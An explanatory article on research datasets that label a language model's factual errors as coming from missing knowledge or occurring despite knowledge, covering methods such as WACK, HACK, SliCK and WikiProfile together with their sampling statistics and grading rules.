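# Datasets that separate what a language model gets wrong despite knowing from what it does not know

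## What is the difference between an error from ignorance and an error despite knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and makes many facts recoverable from them. People can therefore ask the model factual questions, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, and much of the work on detecting and correcting them classifies answers only as right or wrong. A wrong answer can arise in at least two ways. The model may lack the fact, or it may answer incorrectly under one prompt (the text a user enters) even though it answers correctly under another. Since 2024, researchers have been building datasets that label these two kinds of error separately, for one specific model at a time.

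*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model correctly answered "Polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland under a neutral prompt. It answered "Arctic fox" when the same question followed the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate."

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, how many pipers there are in the carol "The Twelve Days of Christmas", which has eleven pipers and twelve drummers. It answered "12 pipers" under a neutral prompt and "12" under a changed one, and never produced "Eleven" in any of its attempts. Someone who saw only "Arctic fox" and "12" would take them for the same sort of mistake, but they differ because the model had answered "Polar bear" before it answered "Arctic fox".

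### How researchers ask and grade the questions

Both questions come from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions with answers. The model has to answer from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. This is called closed-book question answering. In the open-book version, the prompt includes a passage to answer from. The gold answer is the one the source dataset lists as correct, here "Polar bear" for the question about Greenland and "Eleven" for the one about pipers.

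A short program grades by exact match, counting an answer as correct if the model's output contains the text of the gold answer. "A bird" passes where the gold answer is "Bird", but "11" would fail where the only gold answer is "Eleven", though any reader would accept it. The method works best with answers of a word or two, which is one reason the datasets stick to short factual questions.

By this rule, any output without the gold answer is a hallucination, even "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing uncertainty.

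A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time; "Arctic fox" was Llama's greedy answer. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and lower values favour the likeliest answer. If a model rated "Polar bear" only slightly above "Arctic fox", greedy decoding would give "Polar bear" every time and hide how close the two were, while a handful of sampled answers would probably include both.

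The neutral prompt for the Greenland question was a few-shot prompt, which gives a few solved question-answer pairs before the real question to show the model what form of answer to give. It had three pairs like "What is the capital of France?" followed by "Paris". The changed prompt had the instruction about accuracy and only one solved pair, on who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The answer changed, but the prompts differed in two ways, so this example alone can't show whether the accuracy instruction or the loss of two solved pairs led the model to answer "arctic fox".

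### The procedure and its three labels

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the knowledge test, researchers ask the model a question several times under a neutral prompt, called the reference prompt, and compare each answer with the gold answer. If the gold answer never appears, they label the question HK-. If it appears every time, the question goes on to the second stage. Simhi and colleagues leave out questions that the model answers correctly in only some attempts.

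In the second stage, the researchers ask the known questions again with an eliciting prompt, which might add an instruction, a persona or misleading text. They label a question "factually correct" if the model still answers it correctly, and HK+ if the model now gets it wrong.

In this notation H stands for hallucination and K for knowledge, and the sign marks whether the knowledge is present or absent. Stated in full:

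- An error from ignorance (HK-) is a wrong answer to a question that the model never answered correctly in the knowledge test.
- An error despite knowledge (HK+) is a wrong answer, under a changed prompt, to a question that the model passed in the knowledge test.

Three questions to Llama-3.1-8B show how the labels come out.

| Question | Gold answer | Answer under the reference prompt | Answer under an eliciting prompt | Label |
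|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common name for the zygomatic bone | Cheekbone | Cheekbone | Cheekbone | Factually correct |
| National animal of Greenland | Polar bear | Polar bear | Arctic fox | HK+ |
| Number of pipers in the carol | Eleven | 12 pipers | 12 | HK- |

The eliciting prompt for the cheekbone and pipers questions was harsher than the accuracy instruction because it first showed the model example questions with false answers.

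An HK+ label depends on the model, the question and the eliciting prompt. A different model may well give the right number of pipers. A different eliciting prompt may leave Llama's polar bear answer unchanged, or may change the cheekbone answer, since "factually correct" means only that the answer stayed correct under the particular change the researchers tried. A benchmark whose labels are the same for every model therefore cannot record whether an error comes from ignorance or occurs despite knowledge.

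### What "knows" means here

In this work, a model counts as knowing a fact if it reliably produces the gold answer under stated conditions. This behavioural definition leaves open what happens inside the model, and it can wrongly classify a fact as known or unknown.

A model that passes may not have stored the fact itself. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer can be an educated guess based on other facts. For example, a model that only associates Greenland with the Arctic and large white bears could answer "polar bear" six times in a row without having stored anything about national animals. Under the paper's stricter standard, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings of the question, and also when the question gives the answer and asks for the subject.

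Failing the knowledge test is also only weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK* that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to output it, so some questions labeled HK- may concern facts the model does encode. Kim and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model truly possesses a piece of knowledge. Researchers can show that a fact can be elicited by finding one prompt that works, but however many prompts fail, another wording might still succeed.

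The label also does not imply belief or an intent to deceive, although Simhi and colleagues call HK+ errors "dishonest" hallucinations, in quotation marks, in *HACK*. They take the word from a 2021 taxonomy by Owain Evans and colleagues, which separates dishonesty, where an answer does not match the model's internal "beliefs", from non-truthfulness, where the answer is false whatever the model "believes". In *HACK* the word means that the answer does not align with the model's internal knowledge. The procedure does not test for a wish to mislead, and the arctic fox example is not evidence of one.

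### Why the labels matter

If Llama has no record of the number of pipers, rewording the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computation won't reliably produce it. The number has to come from a search, a document in the prompt or further training, and without one of these the model should decline the question. In the polar bear example, the model has already produced the answer, so a better prompt or an intervention in its computation might be enough to recover it.

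An accuracy score counts both kinds of error the same way. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer Oasis may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and be able to say where Oasis first played, but fail on the reverse question. Their title refers to these cases as empty shelves and lost keys. The first is a reason to train a larger model or widen the training data, while the second is a reason to work on how the model uses what it has already stored.

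The argument for separating the two kinds of error is even stronger in research on a model's internals. One popular remedy is steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to shift its output. Steering supplies no new facts, so it cannot repair errors caused by missing knowledge. If a researcher tests it on a mix of both kinds of error, a disappointing average result could mean either that the method is poor or that many of the errors came from missing knowledge.

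The case for using the labels in everyday practice is less clear. A search that returned the right page would presumably correct both the arctic fox error and the pipers error, so a company that already attaches a search to every question may have little use for the distinction. Kim and colleagues reply that trying a few equivalent phrasings often takes little compute and can show that an error needed no outside source. Labelling an error also requires a gold answer, which nobody has when a real question comes in. The datasets are therefore useful indirectly, for training and comparing detectors and remedies.

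### How the method developed

Adi Simhi, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, led the main line of this work with colleagues there and at Google Research. It began in April 2024 with *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method WACK, for Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge. The researchers wanted to study steering, so they needed errors where the fact was already in the model. They sampled repeated answers to sort questions into those where the model does not know the answer, those where it alternates between several answers, and those where it knows. At this stage they discarded the first two types, including errors from ignorance, and labelled each remaining example "grounded" or "hallucination".

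A weakness of the first version was that its closed-book prompts came close to asking for a mistake. To provoke errors, Simhi and colleagues put example questions with false answers before the real question, and they used the heading "wrong answer" both for those answers and for the space where the model would give its own. They also based the label on how far the gold answer fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which is only an indirect measure of what the model would write.

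The October 2024 revision, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, dealt with both problems. Simhi and colleagues changed the heading of the false answers to "answer" and based the label on the text the model generated. They also kept errors from ignorance as a separate category and introduced the HK+ and HK- notation. The revision narrowed the method to closed-book questions, while the earlier paper had also covered open-book ones. A later version, from early 2025, added milder eliciting prompts, such as requests to be truthful.

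Simhi was also the lead author of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (February 2025), which studies errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can produce the right answer. The *HACK* framework (Hallucinations Along Certainty and Knowledge axes) combined the two lines of work in October 2025. It sorts errors by whether the model knows the fact and, separately, by how certain it is of the wrong answer. One measure of certainty is the probability the model assigns to the answer's first token. *HACK* also uses steering to check the knowledge labels.

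Kim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question corrects it, and a confabulation if none does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Kim and colleagues start from a question that the model gets wrong and look for a wording under which it gets it right, whereas the WACK and *HACK* procedures start from a right answer and look for a prompt that makes the model get it wrong. An HK+ dataset therefore consists of errors that researchers have provoked. Simhi and colleagues name this as a main limitation of *HACK*, since errors that arise in ordinary use may have different triggers and properties.

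## How does repeated sampling test whether a model knows a fact?

Both labels, HK+ and HK-, depend on the knowledge test. If Llama had said "Polar bear" once by luck, a later "Arctic fox" would look like an error despite knowledge, even though the model did not know the answer. Researchers therefore ask each question several times and count the correct answers. They must decide how many answers to collect, how random to make them, which solved examples to put in the prompt, and how many answers must be correct for the fact to count as known. The choice of prompts seems to matter most.

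### The test in WACK and HACK

The first WACK paper, from April 2024, used a simple version of this test. Simhi and colleagues collected five answers to each question, each up to 20 tokens long, at a temperature of 0.8, and counted how many contained the gold answer. They treated zero correct answers as a sign that the model did not know the fact, one to three as a sign that it wavered between several answers, and four or five as a sign that it knew. They kept only the questions with four or five correct answers because they thought steering was unlikely to help when the model had no clear preference. They suggested that the model could decline to answer in those cases.

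The later version of WACK and the *HACK* paper share a stricter test:

1. Take 30,000 random questions from TriviaQA and drop those with gold answers longer than five tokens. Do the same with Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and also drop any question with no answer or several.
2. Put three solved question-answer pairs before the question.
3. Collect one greedy answer and five sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, each at most five tokens long.
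4. Check each answer for the gold answer by exact match.
5. Count the fact as known if all six answers are correct, label it HK- if none is, and drop the question otherwise.

Simhi and colleagues added the greedy answer because five random draws can miss the model's most likely answer. The five-token limit reduces the computation the test needs, but a gold answer that fills all five tokens won't fit if the model puts "the" in front of it.

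### SliCK: ten prompts and 170 answers

The stricter test follows a method called SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* to study what happens when a model is trained further on facts it did not know. To do this, they had to sort tens of thousands of facts by how well Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew them. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built by filling templates such as "Where was [E] born?" with entries from the public database Wikidata.

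Each template had ten prompts, each with four solved examples drawn at random from questions of the same kind. For instance, one prompt about the occupation of the geneticist Ron Konopka first gave the occupations of a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician. The model gave one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5 for each prompt, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

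Gekhman and colleagues define a quantity P_correct(q, a; M, T). It is the probability that model M, at temperature T, gives the correct answer a to question q when the prompt contains randomly chosen examples. They estimate it separately for the two kinds of answer:

- P_correct at T = 0 is the number of correct greedy answers divided by 10.
- P_correct at T > 0 is the number of correct sampled answers divided by 160.

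These two fractions determine the category.

| Category | Condition | Example (gold answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_correct = 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | P_correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
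| WeaklyKnown | P_correct = 0 at T = 0 but above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | P_correct = 0 at both | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

MaybeKnown covers questions with anywhere from one to nine correct greedy answers. WeaklyKnown requires only one correct answer among the 160 samples. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact, but this is doubtful when a question has few plausible answers. If a model had no information about Scott McGrew but each sampled answer had a 2% chance of being "journalist", there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 160 samples was correct. Taking more samples means that fewer known facts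 are labelled Unknown, but more lucky guesses are labelled WeaklyKnown.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers, 170 per question, to categorize their full dataset. The *HACK* test needs six answers per question.

### How the questions divide

In *HACK*, nearly every question falls at one end or the other. Simhi and colleagues tested three models of similar size.

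| Model | Dataset | All six correct | One to five correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

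Using SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues report that 24% of questions are HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The counts in their appendix for the training questions come to 24, 25, 17 and 34%. The two middle categories make up about 40% of the questions, compared with less than 6% in *HACK*.

One likely reason is that SliCK varies the solved examples in the prompt, while the six answers in *HACK* all come from one set of examples. If a model answers correctly after some examples and wrongly after others, the test in *HACK* records only one of the two outcomes. Gekhman and colleagues found that the exact choice of examples affects the answer even when they all come from the same template.

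*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned close relative of one of the *HACK* models. Across ten 4-shot prompts, the model always answered 13% of 21,036 questions built from the database DBpedia correctly, sometimes answered 19% correctly and never answered 68% correctly. Of the questions it answered correctly at least once, 59% were only sometimes correct. The same calculation gives a little over 60% for SliCK, but only 5% for Llama on TriviaQA in *HACK* and 14% on Natural Questions. Ten prompts can therefore produce a large "sometimes correct" category without SliCK's 160 samples.

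The result still depends partly on the number of samples. If a model gets a fact right 1% of the time, five samples will all be wrong 95% of the time, while 160 samples will include at least one correct answer 80% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that with n samples, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. For this reason, the study drew at least 16,384 answers for each of its mathematics problems.

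The questions differ too. Pletenev and colleagues deliberately included both obscure and popular people and places. In SliCK, the share of training questions in the two middle categories ranges from 20% for "Which country was [E] created in?" to 71% for "What type of music does [E] play?" Many musicians fit more than one genre, but exact match accepts only the one in the database. Some questions may therefore fall in the middle categories because they have several correct answers, rather than because of what the model knows. Because models, questions and prompts all changed between these studies, the percentages can't show how much each contributed. Running both tests on the same model with the same questions would settle that.

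### How much can five or six answers establish?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with a fixed probability p each time, independently of its other answers. The chance of five correct answers out of five is then p^5, and the chance of at least four is p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p). If the model gets a fact right half the time, the April 2024 rule, which requires at least four correct answers, would count the fact as known with probability 0.19. Requiring all five lowers this to 0.03.

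Even five correct answers out of five are weak evidence about a single question. A model with a success rate of 55% gives five correct answers in a row 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, this result rules out only success rates below 55%. Likewise, five wrong answers rule out only success rates above 45%. The greedy answer helps a little, because if it is also wrong, the model probably assigns some other answer a higher probability than the correct one.

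The labels are better than this suggests, because there are thousands of questions and very few gave mixed results. If a question's success rate is between 10% and 90%, five samples have at least a 41% chance of including both right and wrong answers. For Llama on TriviaQA, only 3.4% of questions gave mixed results, so at most about 8% (3.4 divided by 0.41) can have had success rates in that range. Most of the questions with six correct answers must therefore have had success rates above 90%, and most of those with none must have had rates below 10%. This holds only for the prompt and temperature used in the test.

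SliCK's larger sample gives a much tighter bound on the success rate. If none of 160 independent answers is correct, the rate is below about 2%, again at the 95% level. But the answers are not fully independent, since they come in ten groups of 16 that share a prompt. If the prompt alone determined whether an answer was right, all 16 answers in a group would be right or wrong together. The 160 answers would then carry no more information than ten, and the bound would rise to 26%. The actual bound lies between 2% and 26%, depending on how strongly the examples in the prompt affect the answer.

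### What a temperature of 0.5 does

Temperature changes how often a model outputs its second most likely token. To sample at temperature T, a program raises the probability of each possible token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

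A model might have two possible one-token answers, with a probability of 0.7 for the correct one and 0.3 for the wrong one. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. The model now gives the wrong answer about half as often, although its preference is the same, and this has a large effect on the knowledge test.

| Probability of the correct answer at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Chance of five correct answers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
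|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 17% | 43% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% | 94% |

A fact that the model gets wrong one time in five at a temperature of 1 would thus usually pass the sampled part of the *HACK* test. The low temperature may also partly explain why *HACK* has so few questions in the middle range. At the temperature of 0.8 used in the first WACK paper, the 70/30 preference becomes about 74/26. That paper describes its sampling as beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, so the preferred answer may have come up more often than this figure suggests.

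Facts near a tie can affect the second stage of the procedure. If the model only slightly prefers "Polar bear", almost any change to the prompt could make it answer "Arctic fox". The error would still meet the definition of HK+, but it would come from a weak preference that had passed the test. How much this matters depends on how many of the facts counted as known are near a tie.

### Do other settings give the same labels?

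Simhi and colleagues checked whether their choices mattered by labelling 1,000 random TriviaQA questions under eight configurations. The baseline had three solved examples, a temperature of 0.5, five sampled answers and a limit of five tokens. They then changed one setting at a time:

- a different set of three examples, or none at all (zero-shot)
- a temperature of 1 or 1.5
- ten sampled answers
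- a limit of 10 or 20 tokens

Across the 28 pairs of the eight configurations, average agreement on the labels was 93.6% for Llama, 92.7% for Mistral and 92.2% for Gemma. The zero-shot prompt lowered these averages because it appears in 7 of the pairs and agreed with the other configurations only about 80% of the time. If those 7 pairs all agreed at about 80%, the other 21 must have averaged between 96 and 98%. Temperature, answer length and the number of samples therefore make little difference on these questions, which suggests that few facts are close to a tie.

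Only 2 to 4% of all labels change between one few-shot configuration and another, but that could be enough to matter, because the milder eliciting prompts in *HACK* change only about 4 to 6% of the known TriviaQA answers. The questions with unstable labels may well be the ones the model gets wrong under an eliciting prompt. Comparing the two groups question by question would show how far they overlap.

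Labels assigned with and without solved examples agree 80% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, because two thirds of the questions fall in one category and most of the rest in another. One label in five changes when the examples are removed. This may be because the model doesn't get to its answer within five tokens without examples, or because the examples help it recall the fact. The agreement figure is not enough to tell which.

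Agreement also can't show that the labels are right. Simhi and colleagues say they examined consistency instead of validating the labels directly, on the assumption that a stable result reflects something stable in the model. But the eight configurations shared the same questions, gold answers and exact-match grading. If the model always writes "11" where the gold answer is "Eleven", all eight will label the fact unknown. They will also all label a fact known if the model always makes the same lucky guess. Simhi and colleagues also kept the wording of the questions unchanged and checked only TriviaQA, although the middle range is larger on Natural Questions.

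### Other sample sizes and cut-offs

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, adapted the test to train models to decline questions they can't answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, counted a fact as known if at least seven were correct and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and left out the rest. "Unknown" is a much looser label here than in *HACK*, since it includes questions that the model answered correctly three times out of ten. This may do little harm for their purpose, because a model that is right only three times in ten should perhaps decline anyway. Their method reduced hallucinations about equally well with each of the several cut-offs they tried.

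Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons (units of computation inside the model) whose activity predicts hallucinations. To get clear cases, they kept a question only if all ten sampled answers were correct or all ten were wrong, and they excluded refusals.

*When to Trust Context* (2025) keeps SliCK's four category names but replaces the ten prompts with 32 samples from a 4-shot prompt at temperature 0.5. A fact is HighlyKnown if at least 85% of the answers are correct, MaybeKnown from 30% to just under 85%, WeaklyKnown above 0% but below 30%, and Unknown if no answer is correct. The same name can therefore mean different things in different papers. For example, a fact that the model gets right under every prompt with greedy decoding but only 80% of the time with sampling is HighlyKnown in SliCK and MaybeKnown in *When to Trust Context*.

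The table shows how often a fact with a 50% success rate would pass as known under each rule. For SliCK and for Pletenev and colleagues, a 50% success rate means that the model answers correctly with half of all possible prompts.

| Test | Answers per question | Known if | Unknown if | Chance that a 50% fact passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, April 2024 | 5 sampled | at least 4 correct | 0 correct | 19% |
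| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | 1 greedy, 5 sampled | all 6 correct | 0 correct | at most 3% |
| Gekhman and colleagues, SliCK | 10 greedy, 160 sampled | all 10 greedy correct | 0 correct | 0.1% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | 10, one per prompt | all 10 correct | 0 correct | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 sampled | at least 7 correct | at least 7 wrong | 17% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 sampled | all 10 correct | all 10 wrong | 0.1% |
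| *When to Trust Context* | 32 sampled | at least 28 correct | 0 correct | under 0.01% |

Requiring every answer to be correct also rejects facts that the model knows fairly well. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get five out of five right only 59% of the time and ten out of ten only 35% of the time, but it will get at least 28 out of 32 right 79% of the time. With more samples, researchers can allow a few wrong answers and still exclude facts the model gets right only half the time, which they can't do with five.

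### Who decides that an answer is correct?

These calculations assume that the answers were graded correctly. The answers that exact match accepts are usually correct, but it sometimes rejects a good one. Simhi and colleagues read 40 random answers that it had classified as hallucinations and found one that was essentially correct. With so small a sample, the true share could still be as high as about 11%. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer, and four were either more or less specific than it.

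Grading errors do more harm when they repeat for the same fact. If exact match wrongly rejected a random 2% of correct answers, a fact that the model always gets right would miss a score of six out of six about 11% of the time, but it would only fall into the middle range and be left out of the dataset. If the error repeats every time, the fact is labelled HK- even though the model always answered correctly. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. Several American towns are named Benedict, so a model could give the location of a different one each time and never mention Hubbard County.

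Researchers have loosened the grading in several ways. Pletenev and colleagues accept aliases of the gold answer. Calderon and colleagues collect eight answers at a temperature of 1, grade them with a language model, and require more than half to be correct. This grader can recognise a paraphrase, but it adds errors of its own.

Exact match works less well with instruction-tuned models, which tend to write fuller answers. In a later part of *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues doubled the limit to ten tokens and had these models begin with "The answer is", but still found synonyms and missing answers among the supposed errors in the second stage. They then filtered out errors that were too similar to the gold answer, such as those that contained a synonym or differed by only a letter or two. This removed between 10 and 45% of the hallucinations. The result of the forty checked answers may therefore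 not carry over to instruction-tuned models, though the filters were deliberately strict, so the share they removed is not an estimate of the grading error.

### What happens to the middle range

Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum, from little or no association between a question and its gold answer to a strong one. They write that errors between these extremes are harder to explain. They left the middle cases for later work because these seemed few, at about 5% of the questions in their trial.

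Including these questions would make the HK+ label ambiguous. If a model answers correctly 70% of the time under the reference prompt and then gets the question wrong under an eliciting prompt, the new prompt may have caused the error, or the model may have erred as it already did 30% of the time. Greedy decoding in the second stage doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a small, irrelevant change in wording can change which answer is most likely when two have similar probabilities.

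Dropping the middle cases removes between 816 and 1,220 questions per model and dataset in *HACK*. With prompts as varied as SliCK's, the same rule could remove 40% of the questions, leaving only facts that the model knows very well or not at all. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which applies SliCK's categories to the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids this problem by using only four kinds of question, chosen because they have relatively many HighlyKnown and Unknown facts.

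Gekhman and colleagues kept the middle categories, and training on MaybeKnown facts gave them their best overall results, so these questions are more than noise. Researchers could also keep them in an HK+ dataset by recording success rates instead of a yes or no. They would ask each question perhaps 30 times under the reference prompt and 30 times under the eliciting prompt. A fall in the success rate from 70% to 20% would be clear evidence that the eliciting prompt had made the fact harder to recall, even though the model had never been fully reliable on it.

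## What if the answer depends on how the question is worded?

The knowledge tests in *HACK* and SliCK ask each question in only one wording. A model could answer "Who founded Science of Mind?" correctly 170 times out of 170 and still fail on "Science of Mind was whose creation?" Other researchers have therefore asked about the same fact in several wordings. They then have to decide whether a model knows a fact if it answers one wording correctly or only if it answers all of them correctly, and the HK+ label depends on that choice.

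### Paraphrase tests on early models

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 35% and Microsoft, the right answer, 11%. For "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft came first, but only because Intel's probability fell to 10%, while Microsoft's was still just under 11%.

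A fact may appear in a model's training data in quite different words from those in the test. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. To raise the bound, they collected dozens of prompts for each of 41 relations, such as religion or place of death. They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and made others by translating a prompt into German and back.

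| What counts as a correct answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under one hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Correct under the best single prompt found | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Correct when a weighted set of prompts decides together | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Correct under any of the prompts | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Tiny edits mattered too. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23 percentage points.

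The last row of the table probably overstates what BERT knows, because dozens of prompts give it dozens of chances to guess. Some prompts also reveal the answer. For religion, the researchers mined the prompt "[religion] tirthankara [person]", and a tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism. If BERT gets credit for answering correctly under any prompt, this one could make it appear to know the religion of every Jain in the data.

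*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduces ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Experts checked every paraphrase, and independent readers agreed that 95.5% of the sampled pairs meant the same. The researchers also made the task easier by restricting the models to the possible answers for each relation. Even so, the most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only 61.1% of pairs. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and a third wording with Luxembourg.

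BERT-large answered 65.7% of the facts correctly under at least one pattern, 48.1% under the standard pattern and 29.5% under all of them. For more than a third of the facts, its answer was right under some patterns and wrong under others. Even the strictest score includes guesses. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation, without using any information about the individual people and places, gets 23.1% of the facts right under every pattern, only about six points less than BERT-large.

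### Using paraphrases to collect errors

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used the paraphrase test to build a dataset. They wrote up to four templates for each relation, which gave more than 30,000 prompts, and ran them on Llama2-7B-chat with greedy decoding. If the model gave both right and wrong answers about the same fact, they called the wrong ones known-fact hallucinations. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that the field was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

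This resembles an HK+ dataset, but it counts a model as knowing an answer that it gives correctly just once, and its errors are of several kinds. When the researchers sorted about 200 of them by hand, roughly half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were expressions of uncertainty, like the one about Barrow, or irrelevant text. The researchers also checked only the first ten tokens for the answer, so a model that began with a preamble could be marked wrong even if it went on to give the right answer. Anyone studying false statements would have to filter the collection first.

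### WikiProfile

In WikiProfile, the benchmark behind *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues use both standards of knowledge. They count a fact as stored if the model answers at least one question about it correctly, and as known if the model answers every question about it correctly.

To build the benchmark, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro pick facts from the introductions of Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. It also ran each question through Google Search to find any with several possible answers. One bad question was enough to discard the fact. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten prompts each:

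- Two prompts contain the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The model continues the passage in one and answers a question about it in the other.
- Two direct questions ask for the missing answer without the passage. One stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language.
- Two reverse questions, worded in the same two ways, supply that answer and ask for the subject of the passage.
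- The last four prompts are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

The study covers 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each gave eight answers to every prompt at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the final answer). A language model graded each of the about 4.5 million answers as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other.

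If c answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i).

The other two kinds of answer don't count. E is the set of two passage prompts for a fact, and Q is the set of four direct and reverse questions. The definitions are then:

- The model **encodes** the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E.
- The model **knows** the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

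Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without letting the model think, since a model that thinks might work out an answer it has not stored. They measure knowledge both with and without thinking.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The grades below are invented to show how the rules work.

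| Prompt | Correct / incorrect without thinking | Grade without thinking | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage ending in "along with bassist" | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | not used |
| Passage followed by a question | 8 / 0 | 1.00 | not used |
| Who was the bassist? (Wikipedia's wording) | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Who was the bassist? (everyday wording) | 6 / 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Which band did Paterson form? (Wikipedia's wording) | 3 / 4 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
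| Which band did Paterson form? (everyday wording) | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

This model encodes the fact, because at least one passage prompt has a grade above 0.5. Without thinking, it does not know the fact, because it fails both reverse questions. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". If the last grade had been exactly 0.50, the profile would have been "recall failure", even with near-perfect grades on the other three.

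There are five profiles in all. The table gives their shares for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
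| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

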